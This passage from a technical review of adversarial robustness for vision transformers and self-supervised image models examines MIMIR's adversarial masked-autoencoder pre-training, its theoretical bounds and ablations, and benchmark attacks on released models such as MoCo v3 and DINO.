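The main gain of 3.83 points compares adversarial Selfie with no pre-training, and ordinary Selfie already provides 3.20 of those points. The adversarial versions of Rotation and Jigsaw did worse than the ordinary ones, by 0.55 and 1.33 points. The paper gives the Jigsaw figure as 48.83% elsewhere, so results for what seems to be the same set-up differ by about as much as the effect being measured. Replacing the attack with Gaussian noise worked just as well, with 50.23% for Selfie and 51.25% for Rotation.

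Chen and colleagues concluded that adversarial fine-tuning provides most of the robustness and that adversarial pre-training mainly makes fine-tuning faster. After adversarial pre-training, the best models needed 46 to 50 epochs of fine-tuning, compared with 99 for end-to-end training. After ordinary pre-training they needed 45 to 60, so adding the attack to pre-training also contributed little to the speedup. When the researchers fine-tuned the whole adversarially pre-trained network on clean images, its robust accuracy fell to 0.00% for all three tasks.

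These are old results on a convolutional network, and PGD-20 is a weaker test than AutoAttack. They are still useful because the experiment includes the ordinary version of each task, which many later papers leave out.

### How MIMIR works

MIMIR applies the same idea to the masked autoencoder (MAE). One round of pre-training goes as follows:

1. The computer hides 75% of an image's patches and adds small random changes to the visible ones.
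2. The encoder turns the visible patches into features, and the decoder restores the image from them.
3. A one-step attack changes the visible patches, within 8/255, in the direction that makes the restoration worse.
4. The encoder and decoder process the attacked patches, and the computer compares the result with the clean image.
5. The computer updates the weights to reduce the loss.

Write x for the clean image, δ for the attack's changes, z for the encoder's features and x̂ for the restored image. The loss is

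$$L = \mathrm{MSE}(x,\hat{x}) + \lambda\, I(x+\delta,\,z)$$

The first term is the mean squared error of the restoration. The second penalizes mutual information, the number of bits the features carry about the attacked image. The encoder has to keep what it needs to restore the clean image, so penalizing the total information it keeps is meant to make it drop the traces of the attack.

Mutual information is hard to estimate for images, so Xu and colleagues replace it with the Hilbert–Schmidt Independence Criterion (HSIC). For a batch of N images, let K be an N × N table of how similar each pair of attacked images is, and M a table of how similar their features are. Then

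$$\mathrm{HSIC} = \frac{1}{N^2}\,\mathrm{tr}(K J M J)$$

where J subtracts the averages. The value is high when images that resemble each other also have features that resemble each other. The weight λ is 0.00001.

### Whether the bounds justify the penalty

Xu and colleagues also offer a theoretical argument for the penalty. Take an ordinary classifier F that attacks can fool, and let p be the probability that F gives the attacked image and the restored image different labels. If the attack fools F and the restoration undoes the attack, the labels differ, so a high p should be a good sign. With C classes, they derive

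$$I(x+\delta,z)\;\ge\; H(F(x+\delta)) - H_b(p) - p\log_2(C-1)$$

H is the entropy of the labels that F gives to attacked images, and H_b(p) is the entropy of a yes-or-no event with probability p. The proof first uses the fact that the restored image depends on the attacked one only through z, so its label cannot contain more information about the attacked image than z does. Fano's inequality then implies that if the labels of the restored and attacked images usually agree, one contains a lot of information about the other.

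The lower bound can support a penalty because it sets a minimum for the information at each p, so if the information is small, p cannot be small. With ten equally common labels, the right-hand side is 3.32 bits at p = 0, 0.74 bits at p = 0.5 and zero at p = 0.9. An encoder that keeps less than 0.74 bits must therefore have a p above 0.5.

The bound limits p only below 3.32 bits, which is very little information. Telling the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images apart takes log₂ 50,000 = 15.6 bits, and restoring them takes many more. A working encoder therefore almost certainly retains far too much information for the bound to limit p.

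A high p also does not mean that a model is robust. An encoder that gives the same output for every image is useless because it keeps no information, yet it reaches p = 0.9. A perfect restoration can also give a low p, because the attack in pre-training is aimed at the restoration and not at F, so F may still label the attacked image correctly.

Xu and colleagues add an approximate upper bound, I(x+δ, z) ≲ H(F(x+δ)) − 2p. It assumes that almost no information is lost when F reduces an attacked image to a label, which cannot hold for an encoder that keeps enough information to restore images. The proof also uses the Hellman–Raviv inequality, which limits the error of the best possible guess, whereas p is the error of one particular guess. For example, if there are two classes, the attack always swaps the label and the restoration always swaps it back, then p is 1. But the restored label reveals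 the attacked one exactly, so no uncertainty remains, and the inequality would require 2 to be at most 0.

Their more intuitive argument splits the penalty in two:

$$I(x+\delta,z)=I(x,z)+I(\delta,z)$$

Reducing the total information about the attacked image x + δ need not remove information about the attack δ, even if training keeps the information about the clean image x high. MIMIR's claim that it must relies on x and δ being independent, but MIMIR computes δ from x. The claim can fail even when they are independent. If x and δ are two separate coin flips, each worth 0 or 1, and z is their sum, then z holds 1.5 bits about the sum but only 0.5 bits about each coin. The remaining 0.5 bits are not about either coin alone, so reducing the total could remove them and leave the information about the attack intact.

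The theory suggests a reason to try the penalty but doesn't guarantee that it works. None of the bounds apply to HSIC, because it isn't measured in bits.

The experiments give the penalty modest support. Xu and colleagues pre-trained ViT-T models on CIFAR-10 with the attack but no penalty, a control they call adversarial MAE. After 50 epochs of fine-tuning, its robust accuracy under PGD was 46.28%. They also tried the penalty at three strengths, with HSIC and with another estimate of mutual information:

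| Estimate | λ = 0.001 | λ = 0.00001 | λ = 0.000001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HSIC | 43.17 | 47.60 | 46.19 |
| Matrix-based entropy | 46.11 | 46.75 | 45.66 |

Only two of the six settings beat the control, and the average of all six, 45.91%, is slightly below it. Both use the same λ, which suggests that a penalty of the right strength helps a little. But the reported gain of 1.32 points compares the best of six settings with a single control run.

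### Where the gain on CIFAR-10 comes from

ViT-S reached 26.17% accuracy under AutoAttack with end-to-end training, 50.49% with ordinary MAE pre-training and 53.18% with MIMIR. Of MIMIR's 27.01-point gain over end-to-end training, 24.32 points (90%) come with ordinary MAE pre-training and its additional epochs. MIMIR's own changes account for the other 2.69 points.

Most of the gap therefore depends on the weak end-to-end baseline. Xu and colleagues trained ViT-S end-to-end with six kinds of adversarial training, and two recent ones, Generalist and DBAT, scored only 11.20% and 5.25%. They take this as evidence that methods designed for convolutional networks do not suit ViTs, but poorly chosen settings would produce the same pattern. To support the baseline, they cite earlier work by Mo and colleagues, where a ViT-B without pre-training also scored below 30%.

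The better-matched comparison, between MIMIR and MAE, covers six models, including three sizes of ConViT, a transformer with a mild built-in preference for nearby patches. These are the accuracies under AutoAttack:

| Model | MAE | MIMIR | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-T | 44.27 | 52.96 | 8.69 |
| ViT-S | 50.49 | 53.18 | 2.69 |
| ViT-B | 52.42 | 54.55 | 2.13 |
| ConViT-T | 41.12 | 45.04 | 3.92 |
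| ConViT-S | 51.13 | 52.54 | 1.41 |
| ConViT-B | 54.25 | 55.64 | 1.39 |

MIMIR outperforms MAE in all six comparisons, which is good evidence that it is the better method on this dataset. The gain is usually 1 to 4 points and is smaller for larger models.

The ViT-T result is odd. Under PGD-20, the MIMIR model scored 57.51%, more than the 56.63% of ViT-S, although ViT-S is much larger and is 3.3 points better on unaltered images. It also fits badly with another experiment in the same paper. There, Xu and colleagues fine-tuned a ViT-T pre-trained with MIMIR for 50 epochs, instead of 100, at five learning rates:

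| Learning rate | Natural accuracy | Robust accuracy (PGD-10) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | 76.30 | 47.60 |
| 0.001 | 80.69 | 49.56 |
| 0.01 | 85.62 | 48.78 |
| 0.05 | 85.12 | 50.30 |
| 0.1 | 84.51 | 50.40 |

Fifty more epochs would have to add about seven points to the best of these results, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's finding that ViT-S needs hardly any fine-tuning. An error in one of the tables or an unrecorded difference in the recipe could explain the discrepancy. It is best not to rely on the 8.69-point gain until someone repeats the run.

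The learning-rate test also weakens the case for the penalty. Changing the learning rate alone moved robust accuracy by 2.80 points, more than twice the 1.32-point gap between adversarial MAE and MIMIR. Xu and colleagues measured that gap only at the lowest rate, 0.0005, and they say that adversarial training on CIFAR-10 works better with higher rates. MIMIR still beat ordinary MAE in the six-model comparison, which used a fine-tuning recipe with a higher rate, but no test shows whether it would also beat adversarial MAE at a higher rate. Xu and colleagues have published their code and trained models, so others could test this.

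### The steps on ImageNet

On ImageNet, Xu and colleagues started from a ViT-S without pre-training and changed one part of the recipe at a time. Fine-tuning lasted 100 epochs in every row except the last. APGD is the self-adjusting form of PGD.

| Pre-training | Fine-tuning attack | Natural accuracy | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1-step PGD | 66.02 | 31.40 |
| Supervised, clean images | 1-step PGD | 67.04 | 33.70 |
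| MAE | 1-step PGD | 69.98 | 35.64 |
| Adversarial MAE | 1-step PGD | 68.24 | 19.32 |
| MIMIR | 1-step PGD | 71.02 | 37.22 |
| MIMIR | 2-step PGD | 70.78 | 38.16 |
| MIMIR | 2-step APGD | 68.78 | 42.86 |
| MIMIR | 2-step APGD, 300 epochs | 71.00 | 46.10 |

Robust accuracy rises by 14.70 points from top to bottom. Changes to pre-training account for 5.82 points, of which only 1.58 come from using MIMIR instead of ordinary MAE. Stronger and longer fine-tuning accounts for the other 8.88 points, or 60%. Switching from PGD to APGD adds 4.70 points, almost as much as all the pre-training changes.

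The size of each step may depend on the order, since a model without pre-training might gain more or less from the stronger fine-tuning. A published model by Singh, Croce and Hein gives some indication. It started from ordinary pre-training, had the same 300 epochs of 2-step APGD, and reached 44.04% robust accuracy. MIMIR leads it by 2.06 points, whereas its lead over supervised pre-training under weak fine-tuning was 3.52 points. For ViT-B the lead is 3.98 points. MIMIR also had 800 epochs of its own pre-training, so this comparison is between whole training recipes.

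### A control that collapsed

Xu and colleagues attribute the 19.32% for adversarial MAE to the fine-tuning. When they replaced the one-step attack in fine-tuning with a two-step one, the same control reached 36.90%. Without that explanation, the 19.32% would suggest that attacks during pre-training do great harm and that the penalty more than repairs it.

Their diagnosis is catastrophic overfitting, a term from *Fast is better than free* (2020). In adversarial training with a one-step attack, robust accuracy against PGD can suddenly fall to zero. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (Pan, 2026) tracked this in a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. Robust accuracy under PGD-10 fell from 45% to 0.5% within one epoch, while natural accuracy rose and the model still resisted the one-step attack.

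The model's gradients have become misleading, so a single step along them no longer finds a change that causes an error, and the model is in effect training on clean images instead of becoming robust. Pan found that the cosine similarity between the directions of the one-step attack and a PGD attack, which is 1 for identical directions, fell from 0.82 to zero. A slightly stronger test can also give misleading results. With three small steps, measured robust accuracy rose to 86% while PGD-10 attacks were succeeding. The training loss hardly changes during the collapse, so training does not correct it, and researchers have to check the model regularly with a multi-step attack.

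A common remedy is to start the one-step attack from a random point, but *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) found that this fails at larger bounds. In its experiments, one-step training without a random start or early stopping ended with a robust accuracy of 0.00%, compared with 50.48% for PGD-10 training. ViTs may be less prone to the problem, since ViT-S models trained on small datasets in *SORA* (2026) showed little of the distortion that appeared in convolutional networks. Xu and colleagues' control is a reason not to rely on this, although it is not a typical case of the problem, because its robust accuracy stopped at 19% and its natural accuracy was slightly lower than after the repair.

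The collapse inflated MIMIR's lead over adversarial MAE. The lead is 17.90 points with one-step fine-tuning but 1.26 points (38.16% against 36.90%) when both use two steps. Xu and colleagues mark the collapsed figure and give the two-step result in a note, but a reader who looks only at the main column could attribute almost 18 points to the penalty.

There is no two-step result for ordinary MAE, but it would reach about 36.6% if it gained as much from the second step as MIMIR did. In that case, attacking the images would add 0.3 points on ImageNet and the penalty would add 1.3. For ViT-T on CIFAR-10, the attack adds more than the penalty, 3.97 points compared with 1.32. *Boosting Adversarial Robustness by Adversarial Pre-training* (2023) describes a forerunner of MIMIR without the penalty, which beat ordinary pre-training by 3.46 points on CIFAR-10 and 1.12 on Tiny-ImageNet. Attacked images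 thus seem to help most on CIFAR-10, the smallest of the three datasets.

### How much fine-tuning a pre-trained model needs

Xu and colleagues report that 5 or 10 epochs of adversarial fine-tuning bring a ViT-S close to its performance after 100, and conclude that most of the final performance comes from MIMIR pre-training. But on ImageNet, going from 100 to 300 epochs raised robust accuracy by 3.24 points, twice MIMIR's gain over MAE. For ViT-B, the same extension added 2.36 points with APGD and 0.88 with PGD.

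These results are compatible if accuracy rises steeply at first and then slowly for a long time. Five epochs may be enough to reach most of the robust accuracy, but not to compare methods that differ by one or two points. The conclusion about pre-training is also too strong, because robustness depends on those few epochs being adversarial. When Xu and colleagues fine-tuned the CIFAR-10 model on clean images for 5 epochs instead, its robust accuracy was 0.55%, compared with 0.01% for MAE. After 50 epochs, the figures were 0.28% and 0.29%. MIMIR provides a good starting point for adversarial fine-tuning, but almost no robustness by itself. Measuring how much better its starting point is than MAE's would require adversarially fine-tuning an MAE model for equally few epochs.

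### Smaller gains with other architectures

If pre-training mainly teaches a ViT what convolutional networks have built in, it should help less when the architecture already has some of this built in. Xu and colleagues' ImageNet results, which compare MIMIR with earlier published models under AutoAttack, fit this prediction. A convolutional stem is a small convolutional network that turns the image into the vectors a ViT works with. Swin is a transformer that restricts attention to local windows, and ConvNeXt is a modern convolutional network. Where the table gives two results, the second is from also pre-training the stem with MIMIR.

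| Model | Earlier result | MIMIR | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | 44.04 | 46.10 | +2.06 |
| ViT-B | 50.30 | 54.28 | +3.98 |
| ViT-S with convolutional stem | 48.08 | 48.44 / 48.09 | +0.36 / +0.01 |
| ViT-B with convolutional stem | 54.66 | 54.04 / 55.08 | −0.62 / +0.42 |
| ConvNeXt-T | 48.60 | 48.76 | +0.16 |
| Swin-B | 56.16 | 55.90 | −0.26 |
| Swin-L | 59.56 | 59.68 | +0.12 |

The differences in the last five rows are all within the sampling error of about 0.7 points. Adding a convolutional stem to the earlier ViT-S raised its robust accuracy by 4.04 points, about twice the gain from MIMIR. In MIMIR's favour, the Swin models matched the earlier results with 150 and 100 epochs of fine-tuning instead of 300.

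### Pre-training with noise instead of attacks

Adding random noise to an image takes much less compute than generating an attack. *Beyond Pretrained Features* (You, Liu and colleagues, 2023) changes only one part of the MAE recipe, replacing masking with Gaussian noise so that the model learns to remove noise from the whole image. This single change makes it one of the cleanest controls in the field. The paper then adversarially trains ViT-B models on ImageNet for 20 epochs.

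| Pre-training | Natural accuracy | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56.97 | 19.50 |
| MAE | 69.67 | 34.56 |
| Noise removal | 69.28 | 34.84 |

As with MIMIR on CIFAR-10, nearly all of the gain comes from using pre-training, whichever objective is chosen. The two objectives differ by 0.28 points, well within the sampling error. The model without pre-training was trained for only 20 epochs in total, while the others were trained for 820, so the 15-point gap probably overstates the benefit of pre-training.

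You et al. found a better use for noise removal, as a defence at test time. They add strong noise to the incoming image to drown out the attacker's changes, then clean the image with the pre-trained decoder before classifying it. This gave 33.70% accuracy under AutoAttack without any adversarial training, while the equivalent for MAE, hiding patches and restoring them, gave 2.58%. The advantage over MAE thus comes from the decoder, which most methods discard, rather than from better features for fine-tuning. Random defences are harder to attack properly, so You et al. used the version of AutoAttack designed for them.

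Wu, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Denoising Masked AutoEncoders Help Robust Classification*, combined noise with masking and aimed for a guarantee. Their classifier makes predictions on many noisy copies of an image and takes the most common answer. If the right class has probability a on noisy copies and the runner-up has probability b, the answer cannot change within the radius

$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(a)-\Phi^{-1}(b)\big)$$

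where σ is the noise level and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With σ = 0.5, a = 0.9 and b = 0.1, R is 0.64. The radius limits the overall size of the change, the square root of the summed squares, and not the change to each colour value. Certified accuracy, the share of images classified correctly with a large enough R, is a minimum that holds for every attack within that radius. It cannot be compared with AutoAttack figures, which are upper limits and use a different bound.

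On ImageNet, their ViT-B had a certified accuracy of 57.9% at radius 1, compared with 54.3% for an earlier system with ten times as many weights. Most of the other systems had no pre-training and only 26 million weights, compared with 87 million for the ViT-B. One of these used the same fine-tuning loss and reached 44.0%, but it also differs from the ViT-B in architecture and size, so pre-training may not explain the whole gap. The loss also improved accuracy, raising the certified accuracy of their ViT-L by 7.9 points at radius 1.5.

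Wu and colleagues compared their method directly with MAE, but only with a linear probe. At a noise level of 0.25 and a radius of 0.5, their method scored 45.3% and MAE scored 13.3%. The MAE encoder was not pre-trained on noisy images, and it could not adapt to them because its weights were fixed. Full fine-tuning on noisy images might close much of that 32-point gap. Each result is an average over ten runs, far more than is usual, but the comparison still lacks a fine-tuned control.

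### Newer methods

More recent proposals tend to combine pre-training with other defences. *Towards Robust Vision Transformer via Masked Adaptive Ensemble* (Lin, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) pre-trains two encoders in the style of MAE, one on clean images and one on attacked ones. A separate detector estimates whether an image has been attacked, and the classifier weights the two encoders accordingly. On CIFAR-10, the system reached 90.3% natural and 49.8% robust accuracy. To measure what the pre-training contributes, one would have to keep the detector and both encoders and change only the pre-training objective.

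Lei, Yang and Zhang (2026), in *Zero-Sacrifice Persistent-Robustness Adversarial Defense for Pre-trained Encoders*, adversarially fine-tune two public encoders and train a third on clean images, without changing the pre-training objective. Their defence relies on whichever branch is more confident. They test it on encoders from 11 self-supervised methods, including DINO and MoCo v3, and report gains in robust accuracy of up to 73.86 points. Their attacker builds the adversarial images from the public encoder without knowing the final task. This attacker is weaker than one who can compute gradients through the whole defended model, as in PGD and most of AutoAttack, so these gains are not comparable to MIMIR's.

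## Evidence from attacks on publicly released models

Papers that propose a pre-training method seldom compare it with more than a few others, because pre-training takes so long. Laboratories publish many of their pre-trained models, though, so other researchers can compare a dozen kinds of pre-training without running any. They download the models, add a classifier to each, attack them and compare the accuracies. Most of these studies leave out adversarial training, so they test whether ordinary pre-training alone makes a model robust.

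Released models were not trained to be compared with each other, so two of them usually differ in pre-training objective, number of epochs, image distortions and batch size, and often in architecture or training images too. Attacking them can show which model is more robust, but rarely which of these differences is responsible.

### Eight models under 34 attacks

*Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision* (Çağatan, Tal and Gürsoy, 2025) is the broadest study of this kind, with attacks on seven self-supervised models and one supervised model. The self-supervised models are MoCo v3, DINO, SwAV, SimCLR (a contrastive method), BYOL (self-distillation), and Barlow Twins and VICReg, which train features to be uncorrelated with one another. The main comparison uses the convolutional ResNet-50, because most laboratories released their models in that form. All eight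 networks have 23.5 million weights and were trained on the same 1.28 million ImageNet images. The self-supervised models use linear probes as classifiers.

The attacks are of two types. An image-specific attack, such as PGD, computes a separate change δ for every image. A universal attack computes one change and adds it to all of them. In terms of the loss L that the attacker tries to raise,

$$\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\max_{\delta} L\big(f(x+\delta),y\big)\Big]\;\ge\;\max_{\delta}\,\mathbb{E}_x\Big[L\big(f(x+\delta),y\big)\Big]$$

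with the image-specific attack on the left and the universal one on the right. At the same bound, a perfect universal attack can do no more damage than a perfect image-specific one, so a model can withstand universal attacks and still be easy to fool one image at a time.

These are the accuracies on ImageNet, in percent:

| Method | Unaltered images | Image-specific attacks | Universal attacks | All attacks | Relative drop |
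|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MoCo v3 | 74.57 | 34.04 | 47.82 | 40.53 | 46 |
| BYOL | 74.57 | 32.86 | 45.79 | 38.94 | 48 |
| VICReg | 71.26 | 33.12 | 41.30 | 36.98 | 48 |
| Barlow Twins | 71.20 | 33.14 | 40.24 | 36.48 | 49 |
| Supervised | 76.13 | 31.39 | 37.99 | 34.50 | 55 |
| DINO | 75.28 | 27.28 | 41.88 | 34.16 | 55 |
| SwAV | 75.27 | 27.87 | 37.83 | 32.56 | 57 |
| SimCLR | 68.90 | 26.63 | 38.25 | 32.10 | 53 |

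The figure for all attacks is a plain mean over 18 image-specific and 16 universal attacks. MoCo v3's mean is 40.53%, but its accuracy on individual attacks ranges from 0% to 73.72%. It scored 0% under EADEN, which searches for the smallest change that fools the model instead of staying within a fixed bound. It scored 73.72% under TAP, an attack designed to transfer to other models, which lowered its accuracy by less than a percentage point. Every model's average would therefore fall if more attacks like EADEN were included and rise with more like TAP. AutoAttack avoids this problem because it does not average over its attacks.

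The ranking also depends on the choice of attacks. MoCo v3 leads the supervised model by 6.03 points, and 4.63 of those come from the universal attacks. Nine of the 16 universal attacks are variants of three methods. One attack, SSP, which distorts the features inside the network, left MoCo v3 with 48.56% and the supervised model with 9.43%, adding 1.15 points to the lead. MoCo v3 leads by 2.65 points on image-specific attacks, the type that adversarial training usually defends against.

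The relative drop is the share of a model's original accuracy that the attacks remove. It corrects for different starting accuracies, but a poor classifier can still score better on it. SimCLR has a smaller relative drop than the supervised model (53% against 55%) but classifies fewer images correctly under attack, because its original accuracy was lower (68.90% against 76.13%). Averaging the drop across attacks also hides how it varies between them.

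In Çağatan and colleagues' ImageNet results, four of the seven self-supervised models are more robust on average than the supervised model, while DINO, SwAV and SimCLR are slightly less robust. This doesn't support their conclusion that self-supervised models are consistently more robust. Two of the four, Barlow Twins and VICReg, also score within 0.05 points of each other on 16 of the 18 image-specific attacks. Such close agreement would be unlikely for two independently trained networks, so the researchers may have tested the same weights twice under different names.

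Mehlman and Narayanan (2025) also found in *Adversarial Robustness of Self Supervised Learning Features* that features from contrastive learning resist attacks better than supervised ones. A common explanation is that supervised training rewards any feature that predicts the label, even one an attacker can easily change. But the type of objective explains little of the ranking in the table, since MoCo v3 and SimCLR are both contrastive and come first and last.

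### Differences within one method

Several laboratories have released more than one version of the same model, and comparing these versions gives an idea of how much the other settings matter. Çağatan and colleagues attacked five versions of BYOL that differ in batch size and image distortions. The versions' averages range from 28.44%, for one without colour distortions, to 38.94%, for the standard one. This 10.50-point range is wider than the 8.43-point gap between the best and worst of the eight methods.

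MoCo improved from 17.44% in its first version to 32.40% in the second and 40.53% in the third. Çağatan and colleagues credit the momentum encoder, a slow-moving copy of the encoder, and the small extra networks that later versions use during pre-training. The momentum encoder alone cannot explain the improvement, because the first version already had one. DINO's teacher network is also a moving average, but DINO did worse than the supervised model.

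Training length is another possible explanation. The MoCo v3 network in the table was pre-trained for 1,000 epochs. A MoCo v3 network pre-trained for 100 epochs averaged 35.70%, 3.30 points above the second version. The remaining 4.83 points, more than half of the difference between the two versions, appear only with the longer training.

Çağatan and colleagues summarise the effect of training length as about one point for image-specific attacks and about seven for universal ones. Their detailed results show a larger effect for the image-specific attacks:

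| Method | Epochs | Unaltered images | Image-specific attacks | Universal attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MoCo v3 | 100 | 68.91 | 30.65 | 41.39 |
| MoCo v3 | 300 | 72.82 | 32.97 | 45.30 |
| MoCo v3 | 1,000 | 74.57 | 34.05 | 47.82 |
| SwAV | 100 | 72.02 | 24.36 | 32.93 |
| SwAV | 200 | 73.82 | 25.68 | 36.52 |
| SwAV | 400 | 74.57 | 26.58 | 39.84 |
| SwAV | 800 | 75.27 | 27.87 | 37.83 |

Under image-specific attacks, the longest pre-training runs scored 3.40 points higher than the shortest for MoCo v3 and 3.51 points higher for SwAV. Much of the MoCo v3 gain comes from better recognition of unattacked images, since the share of its original accuracy that survived these attacks rose only from 44.5% to 45.7%. That small rise may be the source of the "about one point" figure. Under universal attacks, the seven-point gain applies to MoCo v3 at 1,000 epochs and SwAV at 400, after which SwAV lost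 two points.

All these networks are ResNets. Çağatan and colleagues could not run the same test on ViTs because the laboratories had not released ViT checkpoints from different training lengths, so their result cannot show whether the long schedules common for ViTs improve robustness.

### When the architecture changes

DINO and MoCo v3 are also available as ViTs. Çağatan and colleagues found that DINO lost less of its accuracy under attack with a ViT than with a ResNet, while MoCo v3 lost more with a ViT.

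| Model | Unaltered images | Image-specific attacks | Universal attacks | All attacks | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO, ResNet-50 | 75.28 | 27.29 | 41.88 | 34.15 | 55 |
| DINO, ViT-S | 76.95 | 37.78 | 46.07 | 41.67 | 46 |
| DINO, ViT-B | 77.99 | 42.58 | 48.15 | 45.19 | 42 |
| MoCo v3, ResNet-50 | 74.57 | 34.05 | 47.82 | 40.53 | 46 |
| MoCo v3, ViT-S | 73.21 | 30.42 | 26.31 | 28.49 | 61 |
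| MoCo v3, ViT-B | 76.66 | 35.47 | 40.28 | 37.73 | 51 |

For MoCo v3, most of the deterioration comes from universal attacks. Under image-specific attacks, the ViT-B and the ResNet both lose 54% of their accuracy. The universal attacks are a poor basis for comparing architectures because many were designed for convolutional networks, and Çağatan and colleagues had to adapt some to ViTs. The results also look odd. Three variants of an attack called FFF lowered the ViTs' accuracy by less than a point each but cut the DINO ResNet's to between 16% and 59%. Another attack, ASV, left every ViT with exactly 0.10% accuracy, the score a model would get by giving every image the same one of the 1,000 labels. The two ResNets still scored about 68% under ASV, which may have malfunctioned on the ViTs.

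The reversal between MoCo v3 and DINO is better supported. Under image-specific attacks, MoCo v3 leads by 6.8 points with a ResNet but trails by 7.1 with a ViT-B. So the ResNet ranking, though it covers far more methods, is not a reliable guide to which pre-training produces a robust ViT.

### Linear probes, fine-tuning and a change of dataset

Çağatan and colleagues also transferred the ResNets to other datasets, including CIFAR-10, and compared the models' relative drops there with their drops on ImageNet. They used Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if two lists have the same order and around 0 if the orders are unrelated. For image-specific attacks, the correlation was 0.79 with linear probes but 0.12 after ordinary fine-tuning of the whole network. For universal attacks, it was high with both linear probes (0.83) and fine-tuning (0.88).

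With only eight models, these correlations are imprecise. Rough 95% intervals are 0.2 to 0.96 for the first and −0.6 to 0.8 for the second. Still, fine-tuning would plausibly disturb the order because, unlike a linear probe, it changes the pre-trained weights that the attacker exploits.

The ranking can also change when only the dataset changes. The next table shows accuracy under FGSM, an attack that takes a single gradient step, at the smaller of the study's two bounds.

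| Method | CIFAR-10, linear probe | ImageNet | CIFAR-10, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 42.8 | 38.8 | 62.3 |
| SimCLR | 37.9 | 24.3 | 67.3 |
| MoCo v3 | 33.0 | 42.7 | 72.0 |
| Barlow Twins | 33.0 | 42.4 | 66.9 |
| VICReg | 33.0 | 42.4 | 68.6 |
| BYOL | 31.0 | 39.4 | 67.0 |
| DINO | 27.6 | 24.7 | 77.8 |
| SwAV | 19.4 | 24.7 | 79.9 |

SimCLR ranks second on CIFAR-10 and last on ImageNet. On CIFAR-10, the supervised model ranks first with a linear probe and last after fine-tuning, while SwAV goes from last to first. The rank correlation between the linear-probe and fine-tuning results on CIFAR-10 is about −0.7, so using the probe results to choose a model for fine-tuning would have tended to produce a poor choice.

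A single-step attack is a weak test, as the CIFAR-10 probes indicate. When Çağatan and colleagues quadrupled the bound, the accuracy of all seven self-supervised models under this attack rose by 19 to 28 points. True robust accuracy cannot rise with the bound, because an attacker with a larger bound can still choose a smaller change. The single step moves every colour value by the full bound and evidently overshoots. Under PGD at the larger bound, no model's accuracy exceeded 0.03%.

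They also asked whether the vulnerability comes from the pre-trained network or the classifier on top. For each model, they measured how far an attack turned the feature vector and the classifier's output vector. With linear probes on CIFAR-10, the outputs turned 3.1 times as much as the features for SwAV and 1.5 times as much for SimCLR, which lost less accuracy. A regression on this ratio and a similar one for distances explained 56% to 85% of the variation in the models' accuracy drops with linear probes, and 5% to 52% after fine-tuning. The classifier therefore seems to contribute to the vulnerability with linear probes, but the evidence after fine-tuning is weak because two predictors fitted to eight models would explain about 29% of the variation by chance.

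Parmar, in *Adversarial and Natural Corruption Robustness of Self-Supervised Vision Transformers*, found a more direct example in a large MoCo v3 ViT. Removing one normalisation layer from the classifier, without changing the pre-trained network, raised the model's accuracy under PGD from 5.98% to 11.32% and lowered its natural accuracy by only 1.78 points.

### "More robust" at less than one colour level

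The size of the changes mostly explains the gap between the fine-tuned SwAV model's 79.9% and the robust accuracy of less than 1% that MIMIR reached on CIFAR-10 after fine-tuning on clean images.

Çağatan and colleagues list PGD bounds of 0.25 and 1 without a unit, and their results fit only if the unit is 1/255, or one colour level. Rando, Naimi and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Vision Transformers trained with DINO*, attacked the released DINO ViT-B with a bound of 0.001, which is 0.26/255, and measured 56.8%. Çağatan and colleagues got 57.9% at their bound of "0.25". Xu and colleagues used 8/255, which is 32 times as large as 0.25/255. Saving an image in an ordinary file rounds colours to whole levels, which would normally erase a change of a quarter of a level.

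Let r(x) be the smallest change that makes the model misclassify image x, with r(x) = 0 if the model is already wrong. Robust accuracy at a bound ε is then

$$A(\varepsilon)=\Pr\big(r(x)>\varepsilon\big)$$

If pre-training moves r(x) from 0.2 to 0.3 levels for many images, A rises sharply at 0.25 and not at all at 1. Çağatan and colleagues report these accuracies on ImageNet under PGD with 40 steps:

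| Model | Unaltered images | ε = 0.25/255 | ε = 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised, ResNet-50 | 76.13 | 35.39 | 0.28 |
| SwAV, ResNet-50 | 75.27 | 26.73 | 0.14 |
| MoCo v3, ResNet-50 | 74.57 | 42.56 | 0.82 |
| MoCo v3, ViT-B | 76.66 | 45.10 | 1.05 |
| DINO, ViT-B | 77.99 | 57.89 | 8.36 |
| DINOv2, ViT-B | 84.42 | 48.60 | 0.69 |
| MAE, ViT-B | 83.58 | 45.33 | 1.92 |

MoCo v3's seven-point lead over the supervised ResNet shrinks to half a point at a perturbation bound of one colour level (1/255), where both models fail on almost every image. Only the DINO ViT-B keeps a noticeable share of its accuracy. The ViT-S that Xu and colleagues fine-tuned adversarially scored 46.10% at 4/255 under the stronger AutoAttack, which is more than the MoCo v3 ViT-B scored at a sixteenth of that bound.

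The table also includes two newer kinds of model, DINOv2 and MAE. DINOv2 was pre-trained on over 140 million images, and its ViT-B was distilled from the largest DINOv2 model. This ViT-B recognises unaltered images much better than the original DINO but is less robust to PGD. The MAE was fine-tuned instead of being given a linear probe, so its place in the table depends on fine-tuning as well as pre-training.

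Rando and colleagues had already found the same pattern in 2022. They compared a DINO ViT-B with a supervised one:

| Attack | Bound | DINO | Supervised |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 77.9 | 80.2 |
| FGSM | 0.001 | 58.9 | 55.1 |
| PGD | 0.001 | 56.8 | 47.7 |
| FGSM | 0.03 | 1.8 | 17.3 |
| PGD | 0.03 | 0.0 | 0.7 |

At the small bound, DINO leads by 9.1 points under PGD, well beyond sampling error. At 0.03, or about 8/255, PGD defeats both models, and the supervised model looks better only under FGSM, a weaker attack. Rando and colleagues concluded that self-supervised and supervised training do not differ significantly in robustness. That conclusion is fair for the bounds that most robustness papers use, but not for very small perturbations.

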